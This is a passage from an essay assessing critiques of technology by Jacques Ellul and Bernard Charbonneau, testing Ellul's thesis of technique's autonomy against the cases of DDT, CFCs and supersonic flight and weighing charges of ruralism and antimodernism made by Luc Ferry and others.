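Matlack also cites a leading professor of sociology who complained that nobody could falsify the book's thesis, because it is largely true by definition. Ellul counts every rational and efficient method as technique, so a regulation that works is technique too. It follows that only technique can restrain technique, but this means only that no ineffective method is effective, so we cannot learn from it whether people can restrain a particular technology or how often they succeed.

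Ellul argues this way about the insecticide DDT. The public first heard that DDT was harmless to warm-blooded animals. Ellul reports that in 1951 researchers found it poisonous when dissolved in fat, that calves developed rickets after drinking milk containing it, and that from 1956 several medical congresses warned of a grave danger to children. He concludes that people can never foresee all the consequences of a technique, and then that "no obstacle can stop it".

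A reader in the early 1960s could imagine several outcomes for DDT. Farmers might go on spraying it, which would show that technique continues regardless of the damage it does. Chemists might find a better insecticide, and Ellul had already said that people abandon a harmful technique only because of some new technical advance. Governments might ban DDT and employ laboratories and inspectors to enforce the ban, which would expand administrative technique. Or a few farmers might give it up because they loved birds, and Ellul would expect them to lose money and change nothing.

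The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Many farmers turned to compounds such as parathion, which break down faster but are far more dangerous to the people who handle them. Some countries still spray DDT indoors against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Ellul's account is consistent with all of these outcomes, but it would have been just as consistent with the opposite ones.

The passage also contains a better claim, because this one could be false. Ellul says that each improvement will bring new side effects "no less disastrous" than the old ones, though of another kind. The poisoning of farm workers by parathion supports this, and the recovery of eagles and falcons after the ban is evidence against it, so a careful count of the harm before and after could come out either way. The problem is treating this claim as if it were the one that is true by definition. When fire crews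 burn a strip of forest to stop a wildfire, someone could describe the outcome as a victory for fire even though the town was saved.

Other claims in *The Technological Society* are testable, and some have failed. Ellul accepted the Marxist criticism that capitalism cannot absorb technical progress, and concluded that automatism would crush capitalism. He also wrote that the world could feed five billion people only through forced labour and a new kind of slavery. World population passed five billion in 1987 and has since passed eight billion. Hunger persists, but most of the extra food came from fertiliser, irrigation and new seed varieties, and producing it did not require a system of forced labour.

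Ellul did better against the American writer Lewis Mumford, who had declared the era of mechanical progress almost over. Ellul replied that radar and servomechanisms had appeared since Mumford wrote, and he refused to assume that progress would stop. Mounier made the same mistake as Mumford. Ellul also expected that farmers would soon widely use "systemic" insecticides, which spread through the whole plant, and they have.

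Frank Elwell, in the AU Press guide to Ellul's sociology, judges that the theory has held up well, citing the growth of large organisations in every area of life and their increasing skill at propaganda and surveillance. These trends are good evidence for part of what Ellul predicted, but weaker evidence on whether anyone can restrain technique, because the organisations that have grown include environmental agencies and Greenpeace.

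The two charges apply to different claims. Critics are right that Ellul's claims about state intervention and the proper use of a technique cannot be tested. They are also right that some of his forecasts are fatalistic, but those forecasts could prove false.

### Ellul's replies, and his defenders'

Ellul answered the charge of fatalism in his January 1964 foreword to the American edition. He says he is describing large groups and major trends, in which individual decisions do not show up, and does not deny that individuals can act freely. He calls his forecast a probability that "may be proved false by events", and names three that would do so: a general war that leaves no technological society behind, the intervention of God, and a growing number of people becoming fully aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual life and deciding to upset the course of events. He compares himself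 to a doctor who can predict the course of tuberculosis but knows that the patient may recover unexpectedly or die of a heart attack.

The foreword shows that Ellul is not a fatalist, since he thinks human decisions could change the course of technology. It does not fit well with "no power on earth", which he left in the same edition, but it is the later and more careful statement, so it seems right to go by it.

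This reply makes the charge of unfalsifiability harder to answer, because Ellul now predicts only that things will go as he describes if people do not pull themselves together. If people fail to restrain a technology, the forecast comes true, and if they succeed, he can say that they pulled themselves together. To refute him, a critic would have to find people who restrained a technology without the awakening he describes, and would need some way to recognise an awakening other than by its success. Ellul's wording provides one, because he speaks of a threat to "personal and spiritual life". People who oppose a technology because it is noisy, expensive or likely to give them cancer are not responding to that threat.

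Some of Ellul's defenders say that his critics have read only half of his work. In 1970 he explained that he answers each of his sociological analyses with a biblical or theological one. Matlack lists *The Meaning of the City* and *The Ethics of Freedom* among the counterparts of *The Technological Society*, and says that Ellul writes about freedom, responsibility and hope in his theological books. Ellul later lamented that nobody was reading his studies together. This was partly his own fault, since he does not mention the pairing in *The Technological Society*.

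The theological books show that Ellul was not in despair, and they help explain why he also campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism. They do less to answer the charge that his sociology is fatalistic, since he did not mean them to rebut that sociology. If the freedom he describes in them changes how societies use technology, a sociologist should be able to observe the change, and Ellul would have to revise his sociology to allow for it. If it changes only how believers live within a technical society, his forecast for that society is still as bleak.

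Other readers call Ellul a dialectical thinker, one who sets opposed forces against each other and discards neither. On this reading he exaggerates on purpose. John Wilkinson, his translator, compared the book to a Platonic dialogue and to Hegel's *Phenomenology*, and thought that Ellul reduced everything to absurdity for the sake of clarity. Katherine Temple argued in 1980 that he describes society as already machine-like only to show where people's present desires would lead. Such readings help make sense of some of his wilder claims, such as that jazz enslaves people or that Montessori's methods covertly adapt children to society, which Matlack calls "rotten sociology" if taken at face value.

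But Matlack also thinks the book's most serious weakness may be that readers often cannot tell whether Ellul is describing society or following out the logic of an idea. I agree that this is serious, because an exaggeration is useful only to readers who know roughly how much to discount it. Ellul gives them no way to tell, so his defenders may answer a counterexample by calling the sentence hyperbole.

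### Autonomy as a law and as a tendency

Ellul said in 1964 that there were no facts to analyse about the developments that could upset his forecast. Such facts now exist, but anyone who uses them to test the forecast has to decide what autonomy means.

Read as a strict law, Ellul's thesis is that a society will not abandon or hold back an efficient technique for reasons other than efficiency, unless the society itself collapses. Ellul comes close to this when he calls it the principal law of the age that people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available. "Efficient" has to mean that the technique is a good and cheap way to do the job people adopted it for, so that one clear case of restraint would refute the law. If it means "best, all things considered", the law is only that people choose what they think best.

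Ellul could retreat to his claim that progress is irreversible for techniques taken together. Refuting it would require a civilisation that gave up more techniques than it gained without collapsing, and there is no obvious modern example. But this claim has little bearing on any particular technology, because a society can abandon some techniques while the total keeps growing.

Read as a tendency, autonomy means that efficient techniques usually prevail when they conflict with other values. People restrain them late, after visible harm, and mostly when they have a substitute, and the restraint lasts only with continued effort. This version is close to Max Weber's idea of rationalisation, which Elwell regards as the background to Ellul's theory. Weber thought that people act from habit, from values, from emotion or in order to reach a goal efficiently, and that the last of these was becoming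 more common relative to the others. A single case cannot refute this claim, but a fair sample of technologies could if it showed that societies restrain techniques about as early and as easily as they adopt them.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace poisonous refrigerants that sometimes killed people when they leaked. CFCs did not burn, were hardly toxic and cost little. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production and, in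 later amendments, to end it. Rich countries had almost completely stopped production by 1996 and the rest by 2010.

The strict law fails here. CFCs cooled refrigerators as well in 1996 as they had in 1930, and when the governments signed, manufacturers did not yet have replacements on the market for several important uses. The governments acted to prevent skin cancer and other harm to living things. A defender of Ellul could correctly say that the governments used the techniques of diplomacy and atmospheric chemistry, but the ozone layer is still slowly recovering.

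The treaty also dealt with competition, the best part of Ellul's argument. Its members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country could gain little by refusing to join. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

Two of Ellul's later claims also fit the evidence poorly. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) goes further than he had in the 1950s and says that technology "has become a system". The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* summarises his definition of such a system as one in which any change to one element changes the whole. When the gas in refrigerators changed, engineers did have to find new lubricants and redesign compressors, but families used their refrigerators as before. Ellul also devotes part of the book to "the absence of feedback", by which he means that a technical society keeps adding new techniques to compensate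 for a harm instead of correcting it at its source. But governments stopped production of the gas instead of only handing out sunscreen.

The tendency fits the case much better. Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and manufacturers resisted for much of that time. Governments acted first on spray cans, for which other propellants already existed. Many of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those too. Ellul's kitchen grinder similarly led to the problem of polluted rivers.

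### Supersonic passenger flight

Ellul used Concorde as an example of pointless progress. According to the Acton Institute's reviewer, he asked what good it did to cross the Atlantic in four hours instead of six, and whether anyone spent the time saved on writing a symphony. Airlines stopped flying Concorde fifteen years after *Le Bluff technologique* appeared, and passengers have crossed the Atlantic at subsonic speeds since.

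Concorde's retirement is weaker evidence against the strict law than it may seem, because an airline that retires an expensive aircraft is doing what automatism predicts. Concorde burned a lot of fuel to carry about a hundred people, and a jumbo jet carried several times as many for much less money each. Concorde's origins are more of a problem for Ellul. The British government tried to withdraw from the project in 1964 but found that its treaty with France made this too costly, and the two countries built an aircraft that only their own national airlines ever bought. Ellul can explain this too, because he says that a technique must pay off "in money, prestige, or force". But almost every decision pays off in at least one of the three.

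The ban on supersonic flight over land is the better test. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign about its cost, its noise and its effects on the atmosphere. Two years later the United States banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over its territory. The ban applied to speed, so it would have stopped a quieter aircraft as well, even if passengers were willing to pay. The government put the peace of people on the ground ahead of travellers' time, and nobody had a faster substitute. This counts against the strict law, though less clearly than the case of CFCs, since supersonic flights over land might have lost money anyway.

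The ban lasted more than fifty years, longer than we would expect from the tendency. It held while few companies had a reason to challenge it. By the 2020s several wanted to build new supersonic aircraft, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban.

Neither case involved the awakening that Ellul's foreword requires. The campaigners worried about skin cancer, sonic booms and public money, and few of them thought they were defending their spiritual life against technique. So his conditional forecast also fails, at least for single technologies, because two techniques did not go the way he describes even without that awakening.

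### Whether a tendency is enough for Ellul

These two cases, in which restraint succeeded, refute the strict claim that technology is autonomous, unless "efficient" is defined so broadly that it means nothing. Technology may still tend toward autonomy, but two successes cannot show how often restraint fails. There are many failures too. Doctors warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, for example, but it was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021.

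Whether the tendency is strong enough depends on what Ellul wanted from it. He says in the foreword that he wrote the book to arouse the reader, and he calls it "a call to the sleeper to awake". A tendency suits that purpose better than a law, because a warning is useless to people who can do nothing. The tendency also supports his advice to ask early what a technique will require of people, since many of them will depend on it by the time the harm is visible.

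The view that autonomy is only a tendency does not support Ellul's contempt for reformers. He could dismiss the solutions of Mounier and others as belonging to "the realm of fancy" only because he thought that every remedy either fails or strengthens the system. If autonomy is a tendency, some remedies will work, and one has to examine each of them. A treaty that removes the advantage of refusing to join is more likely to work than an appeal to conscience, and a ban is easier to keep when few people stand to profit from breaking it. The claim that technology is already out of control, which some of his heirs apply to AI, depends on the strict version of autonomy, in which no remedy can work.

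Late in life Ellul proposed an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. He left it unclear how this would take effect. The Montreal Protocol is roughly this kind of agreement, although diplomats and chemists negotiated it using the methods he distrusted.

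## Charbonneau: attachment to the countryside

Charbonneau wanted the same restraint that Ellul called for in his "ethics of nonpower", but his reason was more concrete. He thought people need nature to be free, so a society that leaves a river alone protects the angler's freedom as well as the trout. Charbonneau's accusers read this as homesickness for the countryside, although he grew up in Bordeaux and spent much of his youth finding ways to get out of the city.

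### Nature and freedom

Charbonneau's "Le sentiment de la nature, force révolutionnaire" ("The feeling for nature, a revolutionary force", 1937) appeared in the internal bulletin of the personalist groups of south-western France, so it can have had few readers. According to Eurozine's *You can get on a plane*, a portrait of Charbonneau first published in *Esprit* in 2025, he wanted the feeling for nature to do for personalism what class consciousness had done for socialism. A socialist teaches a badly paid worker to see his wages as a result of how society is organised, rather than as bad luck. Charbonneau apparently hoped that a clerk who longs for the mountains would learn to see his longing in the same way.

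The anarchist geographer Élisée Reclus had already urged people to cultivate a feeling for nature as more of them left the land for the cities, in his 1866 essay *The Feeling for Nature in Modern Society*. He thought city life opened the mind, and wanted city dwellers to return to nature from time to time without giving up what they had gained. Sébastien Morillon compares the two men in the conference proceedings *Bernard Charbonneau* (Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour, 2012) and finds Charbonneau more radical. "We don't need a Sunday in the countryside," Charbonneau wrote in 1937, but "a less artificial life". He added that a true friend of nature tries to become a real sailor, peasant or mountain-dweller, not a sportsman.

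In the same proceedings, Daniel Cérézuelle explains why Charbonneau thought freedom depended on nature. Because people have bodies, they need to experience freedom physically as well as have it formally, and they can do so only in surroundings that nobody has arranged for them. Society is a "second nature" with compulsions of its own, and the *Grande Mue* is making it as hard to escape as the first. People therefore face conflicting demands, since they need power over nature to escape cold and hunger but must limit that power so that some nature is left to be free in. In *Le Jardin de Babylone*, Charbonneau puts humanity's chances "no more in progress than in the return to nature", but in a precarious balance that people have to keep watching. Earlier generations respected nature because they were too weak to do otherwise, whereas their descendants have to choose to respect it.

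Charbonneau sees the feeling for nature as a modern invention, more common among the bourgeois than among peasants. He asks how our ancestors could have loved nature when "they were themselves nature: brute force and panic instincts". People first had to gain some distance from it, which the Greeks did by reasoning and the Jews by believing in a God separate from the world he had made. That belief left the world as a collection of things that people could handle.

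### Tourism and planning

Industrial society creates the longing for nature by filling the cities with noise, concrete and regulations. It also gives city people cars and holidays, so they can act on the longing. Once enough of them arrive somewhere, they need roads, hotels and rules, and the place comes to resemble the one they left. They move on to emptier places, which are now scarcer and so more attractive. "The crowd flees from the crowd, the civilised from civilisation," Charbonneau wrote in *Le Jardin de Babylone*, and he concluded that the feeling for nature destroys nature as much as the growth of industry does. He considered tourism the most destructive industry because it consumes space.

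Charbonneau also distrusted state protection of what remained of the countryside. He rejected national parks because they protect the land inside them too much and the land just outside too little. In Gironde and Landes, the government itself wanted to hand stretches of coast to tourist developers, and from 1973 to 1982 he fought the planners through a defence committee he had founded. He also feared that the *Grande Mue* would end with laws covering every inch of the earth and "a totalitarian police" replacing the inhumanity of nature with its own. People might then save nature, he thought, but lose the freedom that had made it worth saving.

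Charbonneau's own proposals were modest. They included limiting the number of visitors to islands and caves, building campsites and small hotels instead of tower blocks, and helping owners of second homes live in them all year round. He also belonged to a committee that stopped a ski resort high in the Soussouéou valley in the Pyrenees. Limiting visitors requires someone to count them, so even his gentlest proposal adds a little to the organisation he feared. This is a reason to use such limits sparingly, but hardly a reason to abandon them.

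### The peasant world as a measure

Charbonneau's critics accuse him of ruralism, which means treating peasant life and the countryside as the model of a good society. They say he measures everything against a vanished peasant world and forgets how hard and unequal it was.

Charbonneau's books provide some evidence for the charge of nostalgia. *Tristes campagnes* ("Sad countrysides", 1973) describes how the farming country of Béarn, the old province around Pau, disintegrated in thirty years. In it he writes that anyone who crosses the Sierra de Guara in Aragon shares bread and salt with "the shepherds of Genesis". The shepherds may have thought of themselves simply as poor. He also recalls that he and his companions went more often to one plateau because it was then hard to reach, carrying "the burden of our pleasure" on their backs. As a teacher who could go home afterwards, he may have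 enjoyed a kind of hardship that shepherds had no choice about.

Béarn was unequal as well as poor. One child, usually the eldest son, took over the farm, and many younger brothers either left or stayed on unmarried and worked for him without wages. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who came from a Béarn village, described this system in 1962 and found that by then young women were leaving for the towns and many heirs could no longer find wives. These women lived in the countryside Charbonneau mourned, in the years he watched it decline. Anyone who says that people need the countryside to be free has to explain why these women wanted to leave it.

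Attachment to the countryside was also a theme of the French far right. Marshal Pétain told the French in June 1940 that the land does not lie, and his Vichy government offered grants to families who went back to farming. François, in *Le blé noir*, a study of ecology on the French far right, says Vichy's ruralism defended the countryside as a storehouse of traditional family life and morals. La Rosa's *Charbonneau* (2021) compares Charbonneau with the novelist Pierre Drieu la Rochelle, who declared himself a fascist in 1934. Drieu hated machines, concrete and the decay of the old crafts, and dreamed of a medieval golden age of simple peasants and noble knights. In 1937 he predicted in a fascist party's newspaper that "the France of camping" would defeat the France of the aperitif. Charbonneau wrote his essay on nature in the same year and was organising camps himself.

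### His replies

Morillon, drawing on interviews from the 1990s, says that in 1937 Charbonneau wanted to rescue the question of nature from both right-wing totalitarianism and the soothing country literature of the time. He had no patience with Jean Giono, a novelist who celebrated peasant life in Provence.

His aims were also nearly the opposite of Vichy's. Vichy valued the land because it was supposed to produce large, obedient families, while Charbonneau valued it as a place where a person could get away from his family, his employer and the state, and he opposed policies to raise the birth rate. François distinguishes Vichy's ruralism from the writers it adopted, such as Henri Pourrat and the Swiss novelist Charles-Ferdinand Ramuz, who he says embodied it in spite of themselves. This is generous to Pourrat, who published a book in praise of Pétain in 1942, but François is right that a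 regime can use a writer's love of villages even if the writer never wanted the regime.

Charbonneau also criticised treating the countryside as a leisure product. He thought weekends in the country kept the industrial week going by making it bearable. He feared that food would divide into "chemical chow" for most people and luxury natural produce for the rest. Someone merely nostalgic for the old farms might have welcomed the luxury produce, since it keeps some of them in business.

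In *Le mouvement écologiste* (1974), an article for the radical ecological magazine *La Gueule ouverte*, Charbonneau warns his own side that opposition movements often renew the government, economy, army and police of the society they attack. His example is the Russian Revolution, which strengthened a state that the tsars could no longer strengthen. He thinks the ecological movement has already begun to do the same. In his account, the ruling class suddenly took up ecology in 1970, and its prophet became Sicco Mansholt, whose plan for European farming Charbonneau blames for liquidating the peasantry. Industry had two reasons to welcome the movement. Factories would stop if the rivers became too dirty to use, so cleaning them would be the great business of the future, and the movement would give young people who found industrial life unbearable something harmless to do. Charbonneau wanted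 a free federation of local committees with no leader, and he objected to the agronomist René Dumont's running for president in the movement's name.

The article is an indirect reply to the charge of ruralism, because it criticizes technocrats and Parisian celebrities, not admirers of the old village. But it shows that Charbonneau judged a movement by the kind of power it would support, not by how warmly it talked about nature. He never wanted to return landlords or a marshal to power.

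Charbonneau's idea of freedom helps him answer the objection that young women were leaving Béarn. He thought people become free by tearing themselves away from the surroundings that formed them, as he had done in Bordeaux, and these women were doing the same. By his own account, the old peasants were too close to nature to experience it as freedom, so he cannot consistently use them as his model of free people. At most, he can recommend the life of someone who could live elsewhere and chooses a farm.

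### The comparison with Klages

In the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour proceedings, Jacques Dufresne compares Charbonneau with the German philosopher Ludwig Klages (1872–1956). Klages's 1913 lecture to German youth groups, "Man and Earth", reads like an early ecological manifesto. In it he lists animal species that had disappeared from Europe or were about to, mourns the loss of festivals and folklore, and says that people who worship progress mistake the possession of power for joy. Dufresne thinks Charbonneau would have agreed with much of this. Both men worked outside the universities and avoided their countries' wars.

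Klages and Charbonneau disagree about what went wrong. Klages thought that spirit, by which he meant something like the calculating mind and the will, is the enemy of life. He believed that the two had been in harmony in a prehistoric society ruled by mothers, an idea he took from the Swiss scholar Johann Jakob Bachofen, and that Socrates and Christianity then helped spirit prevail. Charbonneau thought that the Greeks and the Bible had first made it possible to love nature. In *Le Feu vert* ("The green light", 1980), his critique of the ecology movement, he attacks the longing for a religion that would dissolve people in the cosmos and free them from modern anxiety. He names D. H. Lawrence there, not Klages, but the description fits Klages well.

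Klages is a romantic in the strict sense, because he judges the present against an idealised past. Most anthropologists now reject Bachofen's theory of a prehistoric matriarchy, and without it Klages has no evidence that people ever lived in harmony with nature. Charbonneau's argument doesn't require a golden age. He thinks people need to be more conscious of what they are doing to nature, whereas Klages blames the conscious mind for the damage.

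Charbonneau's usual accusers call him too attached to the old world, but Dufresne wishes he had been more attached to it. In Dufresne's reading, Charbonneau sometimes credits an illiterate old woman with an insight into the beauty of the universe that a scientist lacks, but more often describes nature as having no meaning until free people give it one. Dufresne regards this second view as the dead end of modern humanism, which leaves people alone with their own will.

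### Roots and identity

Far-right ecology in France is mostly more recent than Charbonneau's. François traces its theory to former members of the SS such as Maurice Martin, who wrote as Robert Dun in the early 1970s, and above all to the Nouvelle Droite ("New Right"), a circle of intellectuals around Alain de Benoist. During the 1970s de Benoist still dismissed ecological alarm as a product of Christian guilt. Charbonneau had by then been writing about nature for forty years, so he cannot have learned his ideas from this circle.

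François (2022), in *En vert et contre tous*, identifies four traits of this "identitarian" ecology: it seeks to preserve a European civilisation that it defines by ethnic origin, leans towards paganism, rejects the mixing of peoples, and favours local production. A sticker from one of its groups, Terre et Peuple, shows the shrinking share of white people in the world's population, with a call to preserve "(bio)diversity". On this reasoning, peoples are like animal species, each with its own habitat, and immigration destroys them.

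Charbonneau shares the fourth trait, as do most ecologists, François points out, but he rejects the premises of the other traits. In *L'État* he writes that there are no natural frontiers and that the territories frontiers enclose are neither stable nor eternal. Elsewhere he says that by giving him speech, gods and values, society allowed him to detach himself from it. Identitarians want people to stay faithful to what they inherit, whereas Charbonneau values an inheritance partly because it enables the heir to leave. He also attacked the pagan revival, as his remarks on dissolving in the cosmos show. La Rosa adds that Charbonneau called one branch of the ecology movement a right-wing "naturist fundamentalism" and said its only solution for humanity was to turn the whole planet into a nature reserve.

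Both sides nevertheless speak of roots, regions, federalism and resistance to uniformity. In 1975 de Benoist praised the "desire for rootedness" in a cosmopolitan age and looked forward to "islands of local resistance". A year earlier, Charbonneau had praised provincials who defend their land against the projects of the centre. He wanted to save the variety of local cooking and local societies, which he said industrial farming was wiping out. He even wrote in *Le Feu vert* that the ecological enterprise could be called a "conservative revolution", the name of a German anti-liberal current of the 1920s that the Nouvelle Droite later took as its main intellectual reference. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Cinquième lettre d'un bonobo du futur au professeur Flapi* (2023), a polemic in the current quarrel over anti-industrial writers, takes him to mean a revolution that conserves nature. That is probably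 what he meant, though he chose his words badly.

The overlap matters because the far right uses it. François explains that by taking up themes such as the rejection of technology, far-right writers can cite left-wing authors instead of their own, more compromising ones, and start conversations with people who would otherwise avoid them. The economist Serge Latouche, a leading advocate of degrowth, agreed to such discussions, while the sociologist Alain Caillé refused because he feared being used.

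A reader who meets the word "roots" can therefore ask how a person gets them. Charbonneau thought people should take up whatever slows them down and settles them, until a tourist becomes an "embedded inhabitant". On this view, a family from Algeria that moves to a Béarn village and keeps a garden there is putting down roots. The identitarians François describes would say that the family's roots are in Algeria and that it should go back there. Many sentences in praise of the local fit either view, so readers may assume the wrong one if the writer doesn't say how people get roots.

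### A passage on farming

The tourism passage is easy to defend against the charge of nostalgia, since anyone can still compare a built-up beach with an empty one. A passage on farming from *Le Jardin de Babylone* is harder to defend. Charbonneau writes that in Europe, Asia and a few other places, man slowly submitted to nature as much as he subdued it. The landscape was born of "this marriage", in which fields and hedges follow the shape of the hillsides. He says nobody can say where man ends and nature begins, or distinguish the peasant from his country.

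Charbonneau's argument about fields and hedges does not require the past to have been better. People with spades and oxen could not flatten hills, so they worked around them, as old maps and aerial photographs show. France has lost well over half of its hedges since 1950, many of them when the authorities regrouped small plots into fields large enough for tractors. Hedges hold soil, slow floodwater and shelter birds, whether or not the people who planted them were happy. In 2023 the French government announced a plan to add 50,000 kilometres of hedges by 2030, and nobody regards that plan as nostalgic.

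The loss is real, but the change as a whole may still have been worth making. Larger fields helped make food cheap, which matters most to poor people. Charbonneau can argue that France should have kept more of its hedges without showing that life in 1930 was better. He needs only to show that France could have kept them without giving up too much. Cérézuelle reports that Charbonneau offered the old landscapes as examples of a balance, and said that no model of it holds for every time and place.

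"Marriage" is a more doubtful word. It implies that the peasants chose to treat the land gently, but Charbonneau himself says that earlier generations respected nature because they were weak. The line about the peasant and his country is worse. It does depend on an idealised past, because it leaves out the landless younger sons and the daughters who left. A Vichy minister could have quoted it more easily than any other line, and it contradicts Charbonneau's belief that a free person can always be told apart from the place that made him. He could have cut it without weakening the rest of the passage.

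Charbonneau's claim that people need nature to be free does not depend on the past either, but he has little evidence for it. As the Eurozine essay remarks, he reasoned from his own experience and bet that it would hold for everyone. As a boy he felt free when he fished with his bare hands. Other people have first felt free on arriving in a large city where nobody knew their parents, and he would have needed to hear from some of them before concluding that they were mistaken.

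## The charge that criticism of technology is antimodern politics

The philosopher Luc Ferry makes the most general charge against writers like Ellul and Charbonneau in *Le nouvel ordre écologique* ("The new ecological order", 1992). He argues that hostility to modern technology is in itself hostility to human freedom, whatever else the critic believes, so his charge does not depend on showing that any of them were royalists or nostalgic for village life.

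### Humans as makers of artifice

Ferry starts from Rousseau's remark that a pigeon would starve beside a dish of meat and a cat beside a heap of fruit, because instinct determines what each of them eats. People are not bound this way and can eat almost anything, including things that kill them, and each generation can live differently from the last. Ferry concludes that humans have no fixed nature and become human by breaking away from what nature and custom prescribe. They break away by making things such as tools, cities, medicines and laws, so artifice is the means of freedom.

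He also argues that in most past societies, religion and tradition limited what people could change, and each generation repeated the order it had inherited. Ferry and Alain Renaut, in *Heidegger et les Modernes* (1988), describe modern societies as constantly breaking with tradition and settling the resulting questions by public discussion. In their view, technology, democracy and human rights belong together because all three assume that people may change the conditions of their lives. Someone who attacks technology therefore seems to want an order that nobody may change. Ferry writes that hatred of the artifices of "our civilisation of uprooting" is also hatred of the human as such.

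In *L'Homme-artifice* (1996), Dominique Bourg argues from prehistory that it makes no sense to defend humanity against technique as if the two were separate. Humans have never lived without technical objects, he says, and language developed along with the handling of objects. He adds that modern science and industry have not changed this. He calls technophobia "extravagant and dangerous", and finds it in Ellul because he reads Ellul's autonomy of technique as a destiny that leaves people unable to act.

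Ferry and Bourg both see Martin Heidegger behind this hostility. Heidegger wrote that modern technology treats nature as a stock or a reservoir of forces, and several French critics of technology borrow the phrase. He also belonged to the Nazi party from 1933 to 1945. Ferry examines at length the laws that the Nazi government passed between 1933 and 1935 to protect animals, game and landscapes, as evidence that tenderness towards nature can go with contempt for people. A reader who finds Heidegger's vocabulary in a book against motorways has some reason to ask whether the book also draws on his politics.

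### Flipo's reply

The philosopher Fabrice Flipo (2014) answers both men in *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique*. He says that none of these critics objects to artifice as such, only to a particular way of organising it, which they consider recent. Ellul wrote in 1977 that the technical system was a recent invention, and he blamed its autonomy on people who worship technology, not on some force outside humanity. Alain Gras, a sociologist, criticises the nineteenth century for choosing "the power of fire" when other courses were open to it. For Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist and early ecologist, the question was which science and which technique to have.

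This is a good answer to Bourg. Every human being speaks some language, but people can still object when a government forces a particular one on them. Similarly, humans have always had tools, but this does not show that every set of tools suits them equally well. Bourg would have to show that industry did not change the relation between people and their tools. Charbonneau holds, in his idea of the *Grande Mue*, that industry did change it, so Bourg cannot use the opposite as a premise against him.

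The answer is a less complete defence of Ellul, because he defines technique so broadly and calls the choice "all or nothing". If refusing the system means refusing anaesthetics and sewers too, then Ferry is right that refusal would greatly reduce people's freedom, even if Ellul never wanted that result. Flipo can reply that Ellul was describing the choice, not recommending total refusal. That seems true, but readers who take "all or nothing" literally have a harder time saying which artifices they would keep.

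Flipo points out that the English title of Heidegger's famous lecture uses the word "technology", not "technique" in general. This is weak evidence, because the translator chose the word and the German *Technik* covers both. Flipo's stronger argument is that in *Being and Time* (1927) Heidegger treats the use of tools as one of the basic structures of human existence, which he is unlikely to have done if he hated tools.

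The dates also make Heidegger an unlikely influence on the French writers. Ellul wrote his first book on technique between 1948 and 1950, before Heidegger's lecture appeared in print, and Roy traces the book's main ideas back to the 1930s. Flipo admits that some later critics of technology did learn from Heidegger. He says that they adopted his concepts because they found them useful, and that few followed him when he retreated into poetry and offered no politics.

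Flipo's best point is that Ferry, in the phrase "our civilisation", moves from artifice in general to the artifices of industrial society as though they were the same thing. A village that shares out irrigation water through an elected assembly also uses artifice, in both the canals and the assembly. If only industrial artifice counted, people without industry would be less than human, which Ferry certainly does not believe. But Flipo then counts Ferry and Renaut among the most active supporters of the worst regimes because they define what a human being is. Elsewhere in the article he complains about people who lump technology's critics together with Nazis, and here he does much the same to those critics' opponents.

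Nazi policy gives little support to Ferry's connection between fascism and hostility to technology. Flipo notes that the regime glorified technology. The government that passed the nature laws also built motorways, drained marshes and made prisoners assemble rockets. Its example shows that technology can advance without democracy or human rights, whereas Ferry's argument requires the three to go together. But it does not clear any particular critic of technology, since a person can oppose both technology and democracy.

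At the end of his book, Ferry makes a concession that his opponents rarely mention. He accepts that nature has an order humans did not make, that ecosystems are better arranged than most human constructions, and that people have duties to preserve the freedom, beauty and purpose they seem to find in nature. Charbonneau would have agreed with nearly all of this, and he shared Ferry's view that people become free by tearing themselves away from the surroundings that formed them. They disagree about whether people can still do this in modern society. Ferry thinks they can, because modern people can discuss and change everything, while Charbonneau thought that organisation was gradually making it impossible.

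Each of them could cite French cases. In 1974 the government launched the programme that built most of the country's nuclear power stations. Parliament never voted on it, so the question was hardly settled by public discussion. But parliament has repeatedly debated embryo research and assisted reproduction since 1994, and has revised the law several times. How often technical decisions resemble each case is a factual question, and the word "antimodern" does not help to answer it. Bourg headed an ecologist list in the 2019 European elections, so his belief that humans are makers of artifice did not stop him from wanting to limit some of what they make.

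### Ellul's own politics

Ferry has also accused Ellul of a "hatred of work". Patrick Chastenet responds to this, and to the broader charge that Ellul was a reactionary, in an interview with the journalist Agathe Ranc (2020). Chastenet published a book of conversations with Ellul and presides over the association that promotes Ellul's work, so he is sympathetic to him, but readers can check most of the texts he mentions.

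In the "Directives" of 1935, Ellul and Charbonneau proposed to cut working hours and share out the work, at a time when nearly everyone in France wanted to revive production. They wanted machines to take over repetitive tasks, with safeguards to ensure that the gains went to everybody and not to the owners. In the early 1980s Ellul still imagined that rising productivity would one day allow people to retire earlier. Chastenet takes all this as a wish to give work back its meaning. A simpler reading could be that Ellul wanted people to do less dull work. Either way, the position depends on having good machines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Ellul was an enemy of artifice.

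According to Chastenet, Ellul always placed himself on the critical left and in the tradition of revolutionary socialism, with debts to Marx and Bakunin. In 1948 Ellul wrote in the Protestant weekly *Réforme* that anarchy seemed to him the best orientation in the circumstances. He accepted that people in the twentieth century were materially happier than ancient slaves or medieval serfs, and doubted only that they were inwardly freer. He does not seem to have had a particular older order in mind to restore, as a reactionary would need to.

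His campaigns fit this picture but are weaker evidence for it. He opposed the Chevril dam in the Alps, which flooded the village of Tignes and forced its 500 inhabitants to move. When planners in the 1950s wanted to pipe water from the Loire valley to Paris, he replied that they should let Paris go thirsty so that it would stop growing. Chastenet presents him as defending local people against the national authorities. But Charles Maurras also defended the provinces against Paris, so localism alone does not show that someone was on the left.

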